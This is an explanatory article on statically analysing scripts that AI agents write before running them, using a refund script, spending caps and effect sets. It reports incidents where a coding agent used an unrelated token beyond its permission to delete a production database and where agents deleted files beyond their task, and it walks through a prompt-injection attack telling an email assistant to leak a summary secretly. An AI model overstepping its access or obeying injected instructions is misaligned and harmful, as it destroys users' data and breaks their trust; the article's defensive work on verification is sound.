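# Symbolic execution and abstract interpretation of AI-generated scripts before running them

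## Predicting what an agent's script will do: the basic ideas

Program analysis means working out what a program can do by examining its text. Two classic methods, abstract interpretation and symbolic execution, date from the 1970s. Abstract interpretation runs a program on summaries of values, such as "any number up to 50", so that a single pass covers every possible run. Symbolic execution runs a program on unknown values and uses a solver to find which paths the run could take. Engineers have mostly applied both to code that people wrote and meant to keep, such as flight-control software and operating systems.

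An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, which are functions a developer connects to it for tasks such as looking up an invoice, sending a message, or deleting a file. Agents increasingly act by writing short programs that call those tools. A machine runs each program seconds later, usually once, and often nobody has read it. Anyone trying to predict what the script will do has only its text and what they know about the systems it will touch.

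### Why agents write scripts

In the older arrangement, a model requests one tool call at a time, and each result goes into its context, the text it processes at every step, before it requests the next call. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of finding out which of 20 team members overspent their travel budget. In the older arrangement, the model makes 20 requests for expenses, and more than 2,000 lines of flights, hotels and meals enter its context. In the newer arrangement, the model writes one Python script that fetches the data, totals the expenses and prints the two or three names over the limit, and only those names enter its context. Anthropic reports that average token use on complex research tasks fell from 43,588 to 27,297 (tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write), and that a script with 20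 or more calls saves at least 19 passes through the model.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found that agents could handle more tools, and more complicated ones, when given them as a programming interface. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* suggests this may be because models have trained on an enormous amount of real TypeScript but only a small, contrived set of tool calls. A later Cloudflare post by Carey, also titled *Code Mode*, describes two tools, one that searches a description of Cloudflare's interface and one that runs code against it. Together they cover more than 2,500 operations and use about 1,000 tokens of context, while a separate tool for each operation would use 1.17 million.

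Scripts help with jobs that repeat an operation over many items, but a single mistake in such a job is also repeated over many items. On a benchmark of airline, retail and telecom tasks, where each turn needs one or two calls, Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* reports that using scripts left scores unchanged and raised cost by roughly 8 percent.

The change both helps and hinders anyone who wants to check the agent. Carey calls the code "a compact plan", and the whole plan can be read before any of it runs. A supervisor who approves calls one at a time can approve the first refund without knowing how many will follow, whereas a script shows the loop. But the script doesn't contain the data, so a reader can't tell how many invoices there are, how large they are, or which requests will fail.

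Controls that act while the script runs fill this gap only partly. Anthropic advises running generated code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on resources. A sandbox keeps the script away from the host machine, but it has to let refund requests through. If a gate inspects each call as it happens and blocks one, the earlier calls have already run. Meijer makes this argument in *Guardians of the Agents* and proposes verifying the script after it is generated and before it is executed.

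### A command that deleted a production database

On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. The founder, Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. It describes a coding agent, the Cursor editor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for trials. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway, the company's hosting provider, one request to delete the storage volume that held the production data. The deletion took nine seconds and, by Crane's account, also removed the backups, so he had to restore a copy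 three months old.

Railway agrees about which command was run. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the token, which Crane had created only to manage domain names, gave access to the whole account. Deletions made through the dashboard could be cancelled within 48 hours, but those made through the programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

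When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect staging only. The model generated this reply afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what led to the command, although press coverage often calls such replies confessions.

The request contained the word volumeDelete, so a rule that holds every deletion for human approval would have stopped it without any analysis. Telling a harmful deletion from a harmless one is harder. The request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits that didn't show whether it belonged to staging or production, and that information was in Railway's records. A script makes the problem harder still, because the deletion may be inside a loop, depend on a condition, and take its target from the response to an earlier request.

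### The refund script

The following script is invented, but it is of an ordinary kind. Suppose that a support manager asks an agent to refund the small disputes and let the team know. The agent writes:

```
 1  from tools import billing, chat
 2  LIMIT = 50  # dollars
 3  refunded, page = [], 1
 4  while True:
 5      invoices = billing.list_disputed(page=page, per_page=100)
 6      if not invoices:
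 7          break
 8      for inv in invoices:
 9          if inv["amount"] <= LIMIT:
10              for attempt in range(2):
11                  try:
12                      billing.refund(inv["id"], inv["amount"])
13                      refunded.append((inv["email"], inv["amount"]))
14                      break
15                  except TimeoutError:
16                      pass
17      page += 1
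18  lines = [f"{email}: ${amount}" for email, amount in refunded]
19  chat.post("#refunds", "\n".join(lines))
```

Line 5 fetches a page of up to 100 disputed invoices from the billing service, each with an identifier, an amount in dollars and the customer's e-mail address. An empty page ends the loop. Line 12 requests a refund for each invoice of at most 50 dollars. If the service confirms the refund, the script records the customer and the amount. If no answer arrives in time, the call raises a TimeoutError, and the script retries once before moving on to the next invoice. Any other failure, such as a refusal from the service, raises an uncaught error and stops the run. At the end, line 19 posts the list of addresses and amounts to a chat channel.

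Retrying a call that returns no result is common. In Anthropic's own system, a tool call that gets no result within about four minutes raises a TimeoutError inside the running code, and Anthropic says Claude "typically retries the call". Retrying is harmless for a database query but may not be for a refund, since the service can pay the customer and then fail to deliver the confirmation. Line 12 then runs again, with nothing in the request to mark it as a repeat, and the customer may receive 100 dollars for a 50-dollar invoice. The billing service might instead recognise the second request and refuse it, but the script does not catch the resulting error, so the run would stop with some refunds made and no message to the team.

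### Effects, paths, inputs and the environment

An **effect** is anything that a script changes or sends outside its own memory. The refund script has effects on three lines: the query on line 5, the refund request on line 12 and the chat message on line 19. The query counts because the script sends it out, even though it changes nothing at the other end. Lines 13 and 18 only rearrange data in memory, so they have no effects, but they determine what line 19 will send.

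A **path** is one sequence of branch decisions that a run can take. For a single invoice, leaving aside the errors that stop the script, there are four:

- the amount is over 50 dollars and the script skips the invoice;
- the service confirms the refund at the first request;
- the first request gets no answer and the second gets a confirmation;
- neither request gets an answer.

On the last of these paths, the customer does not appear in the chat message, though the service may have paid once or twice. A path through the whole script includes one such choice for every invoice on every page, so the number of paths grows quickly.

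An **input** is a value the script receives when it starts, such as a command-line argument. The refund script has none, because the agent wrote the 50-dollar limit into line 2. If the manager could set the limit at each run, it would be an input.

The **environment** is everything outside the script that affects the run: the invoices in the billing service, how the service responds, the network, the files on the machine, and the rights that an access token grants. Much of the refund script's behaviour depends on it, sometimes in ways a reader of the code would not suspect. Suppose there are 200 disputed invoices, all under 50 dollars, and the service removes each invoice from the disputed list once it has been refunded. The script refunds the 100 invoices on page 1, and the other 100 become the new page 1. The script then requests page 2, gets an empty list and stops with half of the invoices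 not refunded. If the service kept refunded invoices on the list, the same 19 lines would refund all 200.

Real incidents have involved the same dependence. Fortune (2026) reports that a small setup mistake on an engineer's new laptop led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to erase a live website and its database in what should have been a clean-up of duplicates. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* covers a case from September 2026 in which the same product cleaned out an old test folder. The folder contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location, and these pointed to the developer's live files. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* adds that the agent had written its own Python script with a guard against following symbolic links, but the guard did not cover junctions, which are a different kind of pointer. The script deleted the 7,332 files it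 was meant to delete and 48,218 others in 103 seconds. This account comes from one developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online, so the figures should be treated with some caution. If the account is right, the same script would have been harmless on a folder without junctions.

### Three ways to predict a run

Abstract interpretation covers all runs of the script at once by stepping through it with a description in place of each value. The choice of descriptions, called the abstract domain, determines how much detail the analysis keeps. After line 5, an invoice's amount is "any number". After the test on line 9, it is "any number up to 50", so no single request on line 12 can be for more than 50 dollars, whatever the billing service returns. The same analysis finds no upper limit on the number of requests, because nothing in the script limits the number of pages.

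Symbolic execution treats the amounts and the service's responses as unknowns. It collects the constraints under which the script takes a given path, called the path condition, and a solver looks for values that satisfy them. The person checking the script might ask whether it can ever send two refund requests for one invoice. The solver returns an example, such as a $50 invoice whose first request gets no response. A reader can verify that example by hand, which makes it easier to act on than a general warning.

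A mocked run executes the real script in an isolated environment, with stand-ins for the billing service and the chat channel. Suppose the stand-in billing service holds three disputes, for 20, 50 and 80 dollars, and answers every request promptly. The log then shows refunds of 20 and 50 dollars and one chat message containing two customers' e-mail addresses. The manager who asked for the script may well not have expected the addresses. Someone reading the code could overlook them on line 18, but the log shows them in plain text.

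### How a prediction can be wrong

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. "Never sends two refund requests for one invoice" is such a property, so a checker that accepts any script must sometimes give a wrong answer, give up or never finish. The theorem rules out a checker that always works, but many individual programs can still be checked, as in the proof about line 12.

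An **over-approximation** is a prediction that covers every real behaviour and possibly some impossible ones. Line 9 of the refund script tests the amount, and line 12 reads it again from the same record. A crude analysis might treat the two readings as unrelated, ignore the test when it reaches line 12, and predict "refunds of any size". That prediction covers every refund the script can make, but also a 900-dollar refund that it cannot. A warning about the 900-dollar refund would be a **false alarm**, which is a warning about something the script cannot do.

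Some warnings are harder to classify because the script's text doesn't show whether the problem can occur. "Any number up to 50" includes minus 20, so an analysis could reasonably warn that the script may request a refund of a negative amount. That warning is a real finding if the billing service lists credit notes as negative invoices, and a false alarm if it never does.

An **under-approximation** is a prediction that covers only some of the real behaviours. In the mocked run with three disputes, for example, the mock answered every request, so the retry never ran and the log contains no double refund. The double refund is a **miss**, a harmful behaviour that the check did not report. Meijer repeats an old maxim of software testing, that tests can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. A symbolic search that runs out of time after the first few invoices has the same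 limitation, even though it examines many more paths than a single trial.

An analysis is **sound** if it misses no real behaviour, given its stated assumptions. Its conclusions can be wrong if an assumption is false. Suppose a script sends a second refund request only when the first gets no answer, and the analysis assumes that an unanswered request has moved no money. The analysis can then correctly prove that no customer gets back more than the invoice amount. But if the billing service pays the first refund and then loses the confirmation, the customer is refunded twice despite the valid proof. Soundness is also easy to achieve on its own. A checker that answers "this script might do anything" to every script is sound but useless.

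Many everyday checkers are neither sound nor free of false alarms, because they match patterns in the text and do not model behaviour. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) discusses ShellCheck, the most widely used checker for shell scripts, and two attempted repairs to a script that could wipe a user's files. One repair is safe in every possible run. The other differs by a single character, and its delete command can run only when it would erase everything the user has the right to change. ShellCheck did not recognise that the first repair was safe or that the second was certainly wrong.

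## Stating what the script must not do

A program analysis checks only the property someone gives it. If that property is that the refund script never issues a single refund above 50 dollars, the analysis will correctly confirm it, but the manager will learn nothing about the e-mail addresses in the chat message. So before choosing a method, someone has to write down what the script must not do, precisely enough for a program to check.

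### Meijer's proposal

Meijer works through the example of an e-mail assistant with two tools, one that fetches mail and one that sends it. A user asks for a summary of her inbox, and one message there contains instructions for the assistant to send the summary to an outside address and not to mention this. An agent that calls one tool at a time reads that message and may obey it. This attack is known as prompt injection.

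In Meijer's scheme, the model writes the whole workflow before any mail arrives. The workflow is a list of steps in a restricted format, each naming a tool, its arguments and a label for its result. The summarising step refers to the mail only by its label, so the hostile message comes too late to add a step.

A verifier then compares the workflow with a policy. Here the policy names a source (the result of fetching mail), a sink (the body of an outgoing message) and a condition (the recipient is outside the company's domain). Existing analysis tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep can search the workflow for a route from the source to the sink, and the system refuses to run a workflow that has one. The check matters because hostile instructions can also arrive earlier, in a tool's description or the user's request, and the model may then write the leak into the workflow. The system runs workflows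 that pass, and during the run it checks anything the verifier couldn't settle in advance.

The article's argument rests on worked examples, and it reports no measurements. Its workflows are short, straight sequences of steps. The refund script has loops and error handling, so it would be harder to verify.

Another of its examples shows how much depends on the policy. A user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the model writes a single call that deletes `*.txt` because that is shorter. The obvious postcondition, a condition that must hold when the program finishes, is that neither file exists. The call satisfies it, so the verifier accepts a workflow that deletes every text file in the folder. The policy is missing a frame condition, a statement of what must stay unchanged. Meijer adds one to the deletion tool, which states that files that don't match the pattern survive. The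 workflow also needs one stating that every file except foo.txt and bar.txt survives. Deleting `*.txt` violates this second condition, which the user took for granted and never stated.

### Universal rules

Some rules, such as never deleting the root directory, suit almost any script and so need to be written only once. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, suggests two such rules, "never delete outside a jailed path" (a folder the agent is confined to) and "no external email without approval".

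AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Meijer, gives a small example of proving that a plan deletes nothing. Plans in its toy language can finish with an answer, read a file and continue, or remove a file and continue. The rule, NoDeletion, has a clause for finishing and a clause for reading but none for removing. To prove that a plan obeys it, the model has to show that the steps after each read delete nothing, whatever the file contains. A model can still write a plan that deletes something, but no proof exists for it, so the plan never runs. The proof covers only deletion, so it would not show that the plan keeps data confidential or that the interpreter carries out read steps faithfully.

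A universal rule can also be worded too narrowly. Meijer's talk opens with Claude Code destroying one of his source files, and the error message on his slide shows that a Perl command had blanked it. The file still existed, so a rule against deleting files would have caught this only if it defined deletion to include overwriting. The refund script touches no files, and none of the rules in this group apply to it, except perhaps the one on external mail.

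### A declared list of permitted effects

A stricter approach is to list what a script may do and reject everything else. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies this to skills, folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Each skill has a manifest that declares its capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network. Metere defines containment to mean that the manifest declares every capability that appears in a run, including in calls that the system blocked. An analysis can check this before the run by over-approximating the script's effects, which the next section explains. If the manifest declares every capability in the over-approximation, it also declares every capability that appears in the run.

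The manifest may declare more than the script uses. Metere tolerates this because an operator can see the excess by comparing the two lists afterwards. That works if someone compares them, but an author who declares everything passes every check.

For the refund script, the list would be reading disputes, requesting refunds and posting to chat. The script passes, and a version that also deleted files would fail. But the list allows both one refund of 20 dollars and ten thousand refunds of 50 dollars, because the definition includes the kind of effect but not its arguments. If PocketOS had declared that its agent could delete storage volumes in staging, such a list would also have allowed it to delete the production volume. Metere identifies other gaps, including a model that reveals sensitive information in an ordinary message, which uses no capability. His preprint contains proof sketches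 and an implementation with 53 unit tests, so it is unclear how well the method works on skills in everyday use.

### Rules for a business or a task

Most of what a company wants from an agent is specific to the company, such as the rule "Refunds above $50 require approval." *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), the source of this example, reviews 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety to find out how often such rules exist in a form that a program can check. Of these, 49 state no rules for the agent, and 19 state only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without explaining what is unsafe. Only 7 state rules that one could verify against a record of the agent's actions. Benchmarks reflect what researchers care about, and a bank or an airline may well have better internal rules.

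The researchers then took three sets of verifiable rules and found that ordinary program code could enforce 74 percent of them. The sets came from an airline help desk (42 of 51 rules enforceable), an in-car voice assistant (17 of 18) and a medical records assistant (34 of 57), whose rules a language model had written. All but five of the enforceable rules needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the user before cancelling it. Without these checks, when the rules were only in the prompt, GPT-4o broke at least one enforceable rule in 52 percent of the airline tasks and the newer GPT-5 did so in 20 percent.

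These checks ran during each call, when the program knew the ticket and the user. The script's text contains neither, so an analysis before the run has to show either that the script makes the comparison itself or that the condition holds for every possible value. Line 9 of the refund script makes the comparison, but many scripts won't, so 74 percent is probably too high an estimate of what one can prove in advance.

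The rules that Hong and colleagues could not enforce concerned tone, making things up, following a set procedure, and common sense. One airline rule tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly" asks for it. They suggest replacing it with a checkable rule that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This changes the rule, because the tools would stay blocked for a customer who writes "I would like compensation, please".

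Translating a written rule into logic can also introduce mistakes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that enforcement systems give strong guarantees only if the policy they receive is correct, and that existing approaches typically leave the translation to a language model whose output nobody validates. It considers a translation correct if the written rule and the formal one allow the same actions in every state the system can reach. This standard requires words like "sensitive" to have a settled meaning.

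Several projects try to make the translation more reliable. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* has a model generate rules in Cedar, a policy language, in a loop with a critic. *VeriGuard* (2025) derives both a policy function and a set of conditions from a plain-language request, and requires a proof that the function satisfies the conditions. Because both come from the same request, the proof will not reveal a misreading that affects both.

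*NOMOS* (2026) uses a simpler test, which checks whether each translated rule reads arguments that the tool accepts. In nine cases from airline and retail policies, the rule failed this test and would have blocked the tool permanently. In a version for another benchmark, the same mistake meant that the rule never fired. People notice a tool that never works, but they may miss a rule that never fires, because it looks the same as a rule that nobody has broken.

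### Contracts that a model writes from the code

When nobody has written any rules, a language model can read the code and propose some. *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution* (Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues, 2026) applied this to functions in 11 open-source Python web applications. An agent wrote a contract for each function, with a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the result. CrossHair, a symbolic execution tool for Python, then searched for an input that satisfied the precondition but caused a crash or broke the postcondition.

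Such a contract can go wrong in four ways. Suppose that lines 10 to 16 of the refund script were a function that handles one invoice:

- The precondition admits too much. It allows an invoice without an identifier, and CrossHair reports a crash on a record that the billing service never sends.
- The postcondition demands too much. It requires a confirmed refund, and CrossHair finds the run in which neither request gets an answer.
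- The precondition admits too little. It requires an amount of at least 1 dollar, and CrossHair reports a failure in the calling code, which also passes on invoices of 50 cents.
- The postcondition demands too little. It requires at most two refund requests per invoice, which is true on every path, so CrossHair reports nothing.

The first three mistakes produce a report, and a reader can trace the fault to the contract, but the fourth produces no report. Granberry and colleagues have a second agent audit every finding and then reproduce each bug in the real application, but neither step can catch the fourth mistake because it gives them no finding to check.

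An overly restrictive precondition can also go unnoticed in an agent's one-off script. The analysis reveals the problem only if it covers a caller that violates the precondition, and the refund script as a whole has no caller. If a precondition stated that the billing service answers every request, the search would exclude the double refund, and nothing in the analysis would contradict the precondition.

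A model might also arrive at "at most two requests per invoice" by reading `range(2)` on line 10. Granberry and colleagues cite earlier work which found that checks written by language models tend to record what the code does rather than what it should do. One possible remedy is to show the contract to a person. A manager who sees "at most two refunds per invoice" might ask why the limit isn't one. clauz3's *Guardians Synergies*, a design note comparing that tool with an open-source implementation of Meijer's proposal, describes a system in which the agent proposes a contract, a prover checks the script against it, and the user consents to it before the run.

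### Three properties for the refund script

Let R be all the refund requests that the script sends in one run. A careful manager might want these properties:

```
spending cap:       sum of r.amount over all r in R <= 2000
no data to chat:    no value from an invoice's "email" field
                    reaches the text passed to chat.post
no double refund:   r.id != s.id for any two requests r, s in R
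```

The script can break all three rules. Forty-one disputes of 50 dollars total 2,050 dollars, which breaks one rule, and the addresses in the chat message and the retry on line 12 break the other two.

The cap applies to a single run, so if the agent runs the script twice in one day, each run can stay under 2,000 dollars while the two together refund nearly 4,000. A daily cap requires a running total saved between runs. *Tether* (2026), a monitor for coding agents whose rules can depend on earlier events, lists action counts and rate limits as future extensions. A credit note of minus 500 dollars also lowers the sum, which allows another 500 dollars in refunds. Counting only positive amounts fixes this, but no cap can show whether the customers deserved their refunds.

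The chat rule only stops the script from posting addresses to the chat, so a script that posted customers' names would pass. Extending the rule to every field of the invoice would also forbid the amounts, leaving little of the message the manager asked for. The rule also wouldn't stop the script from printing the list, which would put the addresses in the model's context, and the model could then post them itself at the next step.

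The rule on double refunds is stricter than the manager needs, since it forbids a retry even when the first request never reached the billing service. It is also too loose, because it allows the script to refund one purchase twice if it appears under two invoice numbers, or to repeat a refund that a colleague made by hand that morning. Deleting the retry would not be enough to satisfy the rule. If the service keeps refunded invoices on the list and a new dispute arrives at the top during the run, the last invoice on page 1 moves to page 2, and the script refunds it again.

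The choice of tool limits which of these prohibitions one can state. The contracts in clauz3 can add up amounts and require distinct identifiers, but according to the design note they keep no general record of where a value came from. They can therefore restrict who receives a message but not what data goes into it. The implementation of Meijer's proposal has rules for data flow and for the order of calls.

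### Proving the wrong property

The third property could instead have said that, while handling an invoice, the script sends no further refund request once the service has confirmed one. The `break` on line 14 makes this true whatever the service does, and an analysis could prove it. But the proof would not rule out the double refund, because the property is about confirmations and the manager cares about payments. A solver could not detect this mismatch, because its input does not include what the manager wants.

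The request itself may be too unclear to translate. The manager said to refund the small disputes and let the team know, which contains none of the three properties. When Hong and colleagues tried to work out the rules implied by existing benchmarks, they found one in which an agent was supposed to refuse a question about whether a sales lead was qualified, as a breach of privacy, but answer a nearly identical question elsewhere, so no single rule fits both.

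A simple safeguard is to test each property on a script that everyone agrees is harmful. The postcondition about foo.txt and bar.txt accepts `*.txt`, and the rule about confirmations accepts a retry that pays twice. From either result, the author would know to write a stronger property before trusting a pass on a script that nobody has read.

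## Bounding every possible effect with abstract interpretation

Checking whether the refund script can break its spending cap means considering every possible run, so abstract interpretation suits the task. Cousot and Cousot (1977) set out the general method in *Abstract interpretation* and showed that several earlier, seemingly unrelated program analyses were special cases of it.

### Summaries and how they combine

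A summary stands for a set of values. For example, the interval [0, 50] stands for every number from 0 to 50. A round bracket means the interval excludes that endpoint, so [0, ∞) stands for zero and every number above it.

The summaries in an abstract domain are ordered by what they cover, so [0, 50] comes below [0, 100]. The top summary is (−∞, ∞), which covers every number and so rules nothing out. The bottom summary is empty and describes a line that no run can reach. The order is a **lattice** if any two summaries have a smallest summary that covers both, called their **join**, and a largest summary that both cover, called their meet.

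Each kind of statement has a transfer function, a rule that turns the summary before the statement into the summary after it. For an addition, the rule adds the two lower ends together and the two upper ends together, so [0, 50] plus [0, 50] is [0, 100]. For a test, it narrows the interval, as line 9 of the refund script limits the amount to (−∞, 50]. Cousot and Cousot require these functions to preserve the order, so a wider summary before a statement never gives a narrower one after it.

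Where two branches merge, the analysis takes the join. Suppose one branch sets a refund to 0 dollars and the other sets it to 50. The join is [0, 50], which includes 20 even though no run produces it. A domain of sets would keep exactly {0, 50}, but its sets can grow without limit in a loop.

### The total of the refunds

The refund script never adds up its refunds, so the analysis needs to add a counter, `total`, that starts at 0 and rises by the invoice amount just before each request on line 12, including retries. For this calculation, the script's three nested loops are equivalent to one loop that sends one request per pass. For now, we assume that every invoice amount lies in [0, 50].

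Let X be the summary of `total` at the start of a pass. A run gets there either from the beginning, when `total` is 0, or from an earlier pass, which added between 0 and 50 dollars:

```
X = join([0, 0], X + [0, 50])
```

A **fixpoint** is a value of X that satisfies this equation. Any fixpoint covers every run, however many passes it makes, because it covers the starting value and, if it covers `total` before a pass, it also covers `total` after that pass. The useless summary (−∞, ∞) is a fixpoint too, so the one to look for is the smallest. The analysis starts from [0, 0] and keeps putting the result back into the right-hand side:

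```
[0, 0]   [0, 50]   [0, 100]   [0, 150]   ...
```

This sequence never settles, because nothing in the script limits the number of passes. For such sequences, Cousot and Cousot approximate the fixpoint in a finite number of steps. **Widening** compares two successive summaries and moves any changed bound to infinity. Between [0, 0] and [0, 50] only the upper bound changed, so the widened summary is [0, ∞). Another pass gives [0, ∞) again, so the analysis stops.

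The infinite bound is accurate here, because enough disputes would take the total past any amount, including the manager's $2,000 cap.

Now suppose that the agent sets `total` to 0 on line 3 and adds two lines just before line 12:

```
if total >= 1000: raise SystemExit
total += inv["amount"]
```

The guard removes everything from 1,000 upwards before the addition. Widening still overshoots, but a further step repairs the damage:

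```
start                     [0, 0]
one pass                  [0, 50]
widen                     [0, ∞)
apply the guard           [0, 1000)
add one request           [0, 1050)
join with the start       [0, 1050)
narrow                    [0, 1050)
one more pass             [0, 1050)   no change
```

**Narrowing** runs the loop once more from the widened summary and replaces infinite bounds with any finite bounds that result. This is safe because the widened summary already covers every run, so the result of another pass does too. *A Tutorial on Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2019) describes widening as extrapolation and narrowing as interpolation.

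The result proves that the cap holds, since a total below 1,050 dollars is also below 2,000. It also shows that the total can pass 1,000 dollars, because the guard tests the total before adding to it. If the total is 999 dollars, the guard lets another 50 through.

The position of the counter also matters. An agent could easily put the addition after line 12, next to the line that records the refund. The variable would then count only confirmed refunds and stay below 1,050, while any number of requests could time out uncounted. An analysis of the script's variable would report that bound, but one that added its own counter before line 12 would return [0, ∞).

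### Amounts below zero

The lower limit of 0 was an assumption, and the script guarantees only (−∞, 50]. If we drop that assumption, the intervals for `total` without the guard are (−∞, 50], (−∞, 100] and so on, which widening extends to (−∞, ∞). With the guard, the result is (−∞, 1050).

`total` no longer has a lower bound, though it still has an upper one. The cap therefore holds as the manager wrote it, because it limits the sum, but the sum no longer limits the money that customers receive. Credit notes offset refunds, so payments can grow without limit while `total` stays below 1,050.

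Changing the test on line 9 to `0 < inv["amount"] <= LIMIT` restores the earlier result. Assuming in the analysis that the billing service never lists a negative amount would give the same interval without changing the script, but somebody would have to check that assumption.

Negative amounts also expose a weakness of intervals. Suppose that the agent writes a more careful guard:

```
if total + inv["amount"] > 1000: raise SystemExit
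total += inv["amount"]
```

This version never lets `total` go above 1,000, but the interval analysis can't prove this. *Non-Relational Numerical Abstract Domains* (Miné, 2024) classifies intervals as a non-relational domain, which means they hold one summary per variable and nothing about how two variables relate. After the test, the analysis must turn "total plus amount is at most 1,000" into separate limits on `total` and on the amount. If amounts lie in [0, 50], it can conclude that `total` is at most 1,000, and the addition then gives [0, 1050], whose upper limit is 50 dollars too high. If amounts can be negative with no lower limit, any `total` could pass the test, so the test puts no limit on `total`. The result is then (−∞, ∞), so this safer version gets a worse prediction than the other one, and the warning about the cap is a false alarm.

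A relational domain, which stores facts about pairs of variables, would avoid this but use more memory and time. Rewriting the script so that it puts the sum in a variable, tests that variable and then copies it to `total` also avoids the problem, with less computation. The interval analysis then gives (−∞, 1000]. The prompt for the model that writes the script could include an instruction to use this form.

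### Hosts, paths and effects

Most of the dangerous values in a script are strings, and the right domain for a string depends on how the script uses it. The simplest domain is a set of possible strings. The channel on line 19 is always `#refunds`, so its summary is a set with one member, and a branch that chose another channel would add a second. When a set grows too large, analyses usually replace it with something coarser, such as a common prefix.

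File paths can be summarized by their prefix. If a script builds a path from `/tmp/job/` and an unknown name, the summary is "starts with /tmp/job/". The file could still be outside that folder, because the name could contain `../`, which refers to the parent folder. A sound transfer function for deleting or writing a file has to allow for that.

For each network request, the analysis must compute the set of possible hosts. If a URL consists of `https://api.example.com/` followed by an unknown string, the host is certain because the final slash ends the host name. Without that slash, the unknown string could begin with `.attacker.net/`, and the request would go to `api.example.com.attacker.net`. Python's requests library also follows redirects by default, so the script's text determines at most the host of the first request.

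Patterns can describe the format of a longer text. For example, each line that the refund script posts to chat consists of any string, a colon, a dollar sign and a number. The pattern doesn't show that the string is a customer's e-mail address, which requires labels that stay attached to the data.

An effect set combines these domains. Each member pairs a kind of effect with summaries of its arguments. For the original refund script it would be:

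```
billing.list_disputed   page in [1, ∞)
billing.refund          amount in (−∞, 50], id any string
chat.post               channel "#refunds", text any string
```

The analysis produces this list in one pass over the script, and the list covers every execution path. It shows that the script deletes no files and contacts no services other than billing and chat, provided that the two tools do only what their names suggest. The list doesn't include how many times each effect occurs or in what order, and calculating how much money a loop could move requires a separate bound on its number of iterations.

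### One unknown string

How much precision the analysis loses to an unknown string depends on where the script uses it. Suppose the refund script sent a notice to an address stored in the invoice, with `requests.post(inv["callback"])`. The analysis would record a network request to any host. That would violate a rule against contacting outside hosts, but the other recorded effects would not change, and the analysis could still prove that the script deletes nothing. A test that compares the host with a list of approved ones would restore the precision, as line 9 does for amounts.

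The analysis loses much more precision when the string selects code. `importlib.import_module(inv["plugin"])` loads a module whose name comes from the invoice, and loading a module runs it, so the only sound summary of the effects is "anything". With `eval(inv["rule"])`, which runs a string as Python, the string can also change the script itself, for example by raising `LIMIT` or replacing `billing.refund` with another function. This invalidates even the proof that no request exceeds 50 dollars.

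The analysis is more precise when it can narrow down the module name. If the only possible names are `json` and `csv`, it can analyse both modules and join the results. A good string domain can therefore keep the analysis from having to assume that the import could have any effect.

After a collapse, a harmless script that uses `eval` to work out a sum gets the same result as one that wipes a disk. Metere accepts this loss of precision. In his method, any reachable `eval`, `exec` or similar construct sets the effects of the whole program to "anything". Starting another program does the same for that program's part of the run, unless the analysis has covered it too. An operator must then remove the construct or do without the proof. He argues that such constructs are rare in well-curated skills, and that skills which need them, such as one for running code, shouldn't aim for a proof. One-off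 scripts are a harder case because nobody curates them and coding agents' scripts commonly start other programs.

### Effect sets for agent skills

Two projects from 2026 have applied these ideas to skills, and in both the released code does less than the theory requires.

Metere's method has three layers. The first is the static check, which compares each script's effects with the skill's manifest. It relies on a table of library functions, which lists `open(p, 'w')`, for instance, as an irreversible file write to whatever the summary of `p` covers. The second is a typed interface between the model and its tools that accepts only calls whose capability the manifest declares. The third is a search through every session up to a fixed length for one in which something changed without an approved entry in the audit log.

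In his worked example, a skill fetches a web page and summarises it. The manifest declares network access to `*.example.com` and reading from the folder `./.cache/`. The analysis finds both effects and an undeclared write to `./.cache/`. The operator can add the write to the manifest or change the script. Such a check could plausibly find scripts that have drifted from their descriptions, and most of these mismatches are probably harmless.

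According to the worked example, its results came from Semgrep and the SMT solver Z3, which took a few seconds to cover sessions of 100 steps. By default, the released code instead looks for effects with regular expressions and enumerates sessions one by one. With three declared capabilities and 100 steps, there are 4^100 possible sessions, about 10^60, which is too many to enumerate. Metere's estimate for enumeration only goes up to eight steps with ten capabilities. The 53 passing tests are for this default version, not the one in the worked example.

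Metere's soundness theorem assumes an analyser that recognises every construct able to run hidden code. In Python, a regular expression that looks for the word `eval` misses `getattr(builtins, "ev" + "al")`, which returns the same function. It also doesn't follow a URL from the line that builds it to the line that uses it. The theorem would hold for an analyser that handled both cases, but the released scanner doesn't have that guarantee.

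Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, uses a coarser domain. His tool, SkillFortify, gives each skill one of four access levels (none, read, write or admin) for each of eight resources, such as the file system, the network and the shell. It raises these levels based on patterns in the skill's text. For example, a URL raises network access to at least read, and a shell command raises shell access to write. SkillFortify reports any level above the one that the skill declares.

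The rules only ever raise a level, so a second pass through a loop changes nothing. Bhardwaj points out that his implementation therefore reaches the fixpoint without repeated passes. It is this simple because it doesn't track numbers, hosts or paths. As a result, "write to the network" covers both a message to the company's own chat and an upload to an attacker. Even a script limited to "read from the network" can leak a password by putting it in the address of a page it reads.

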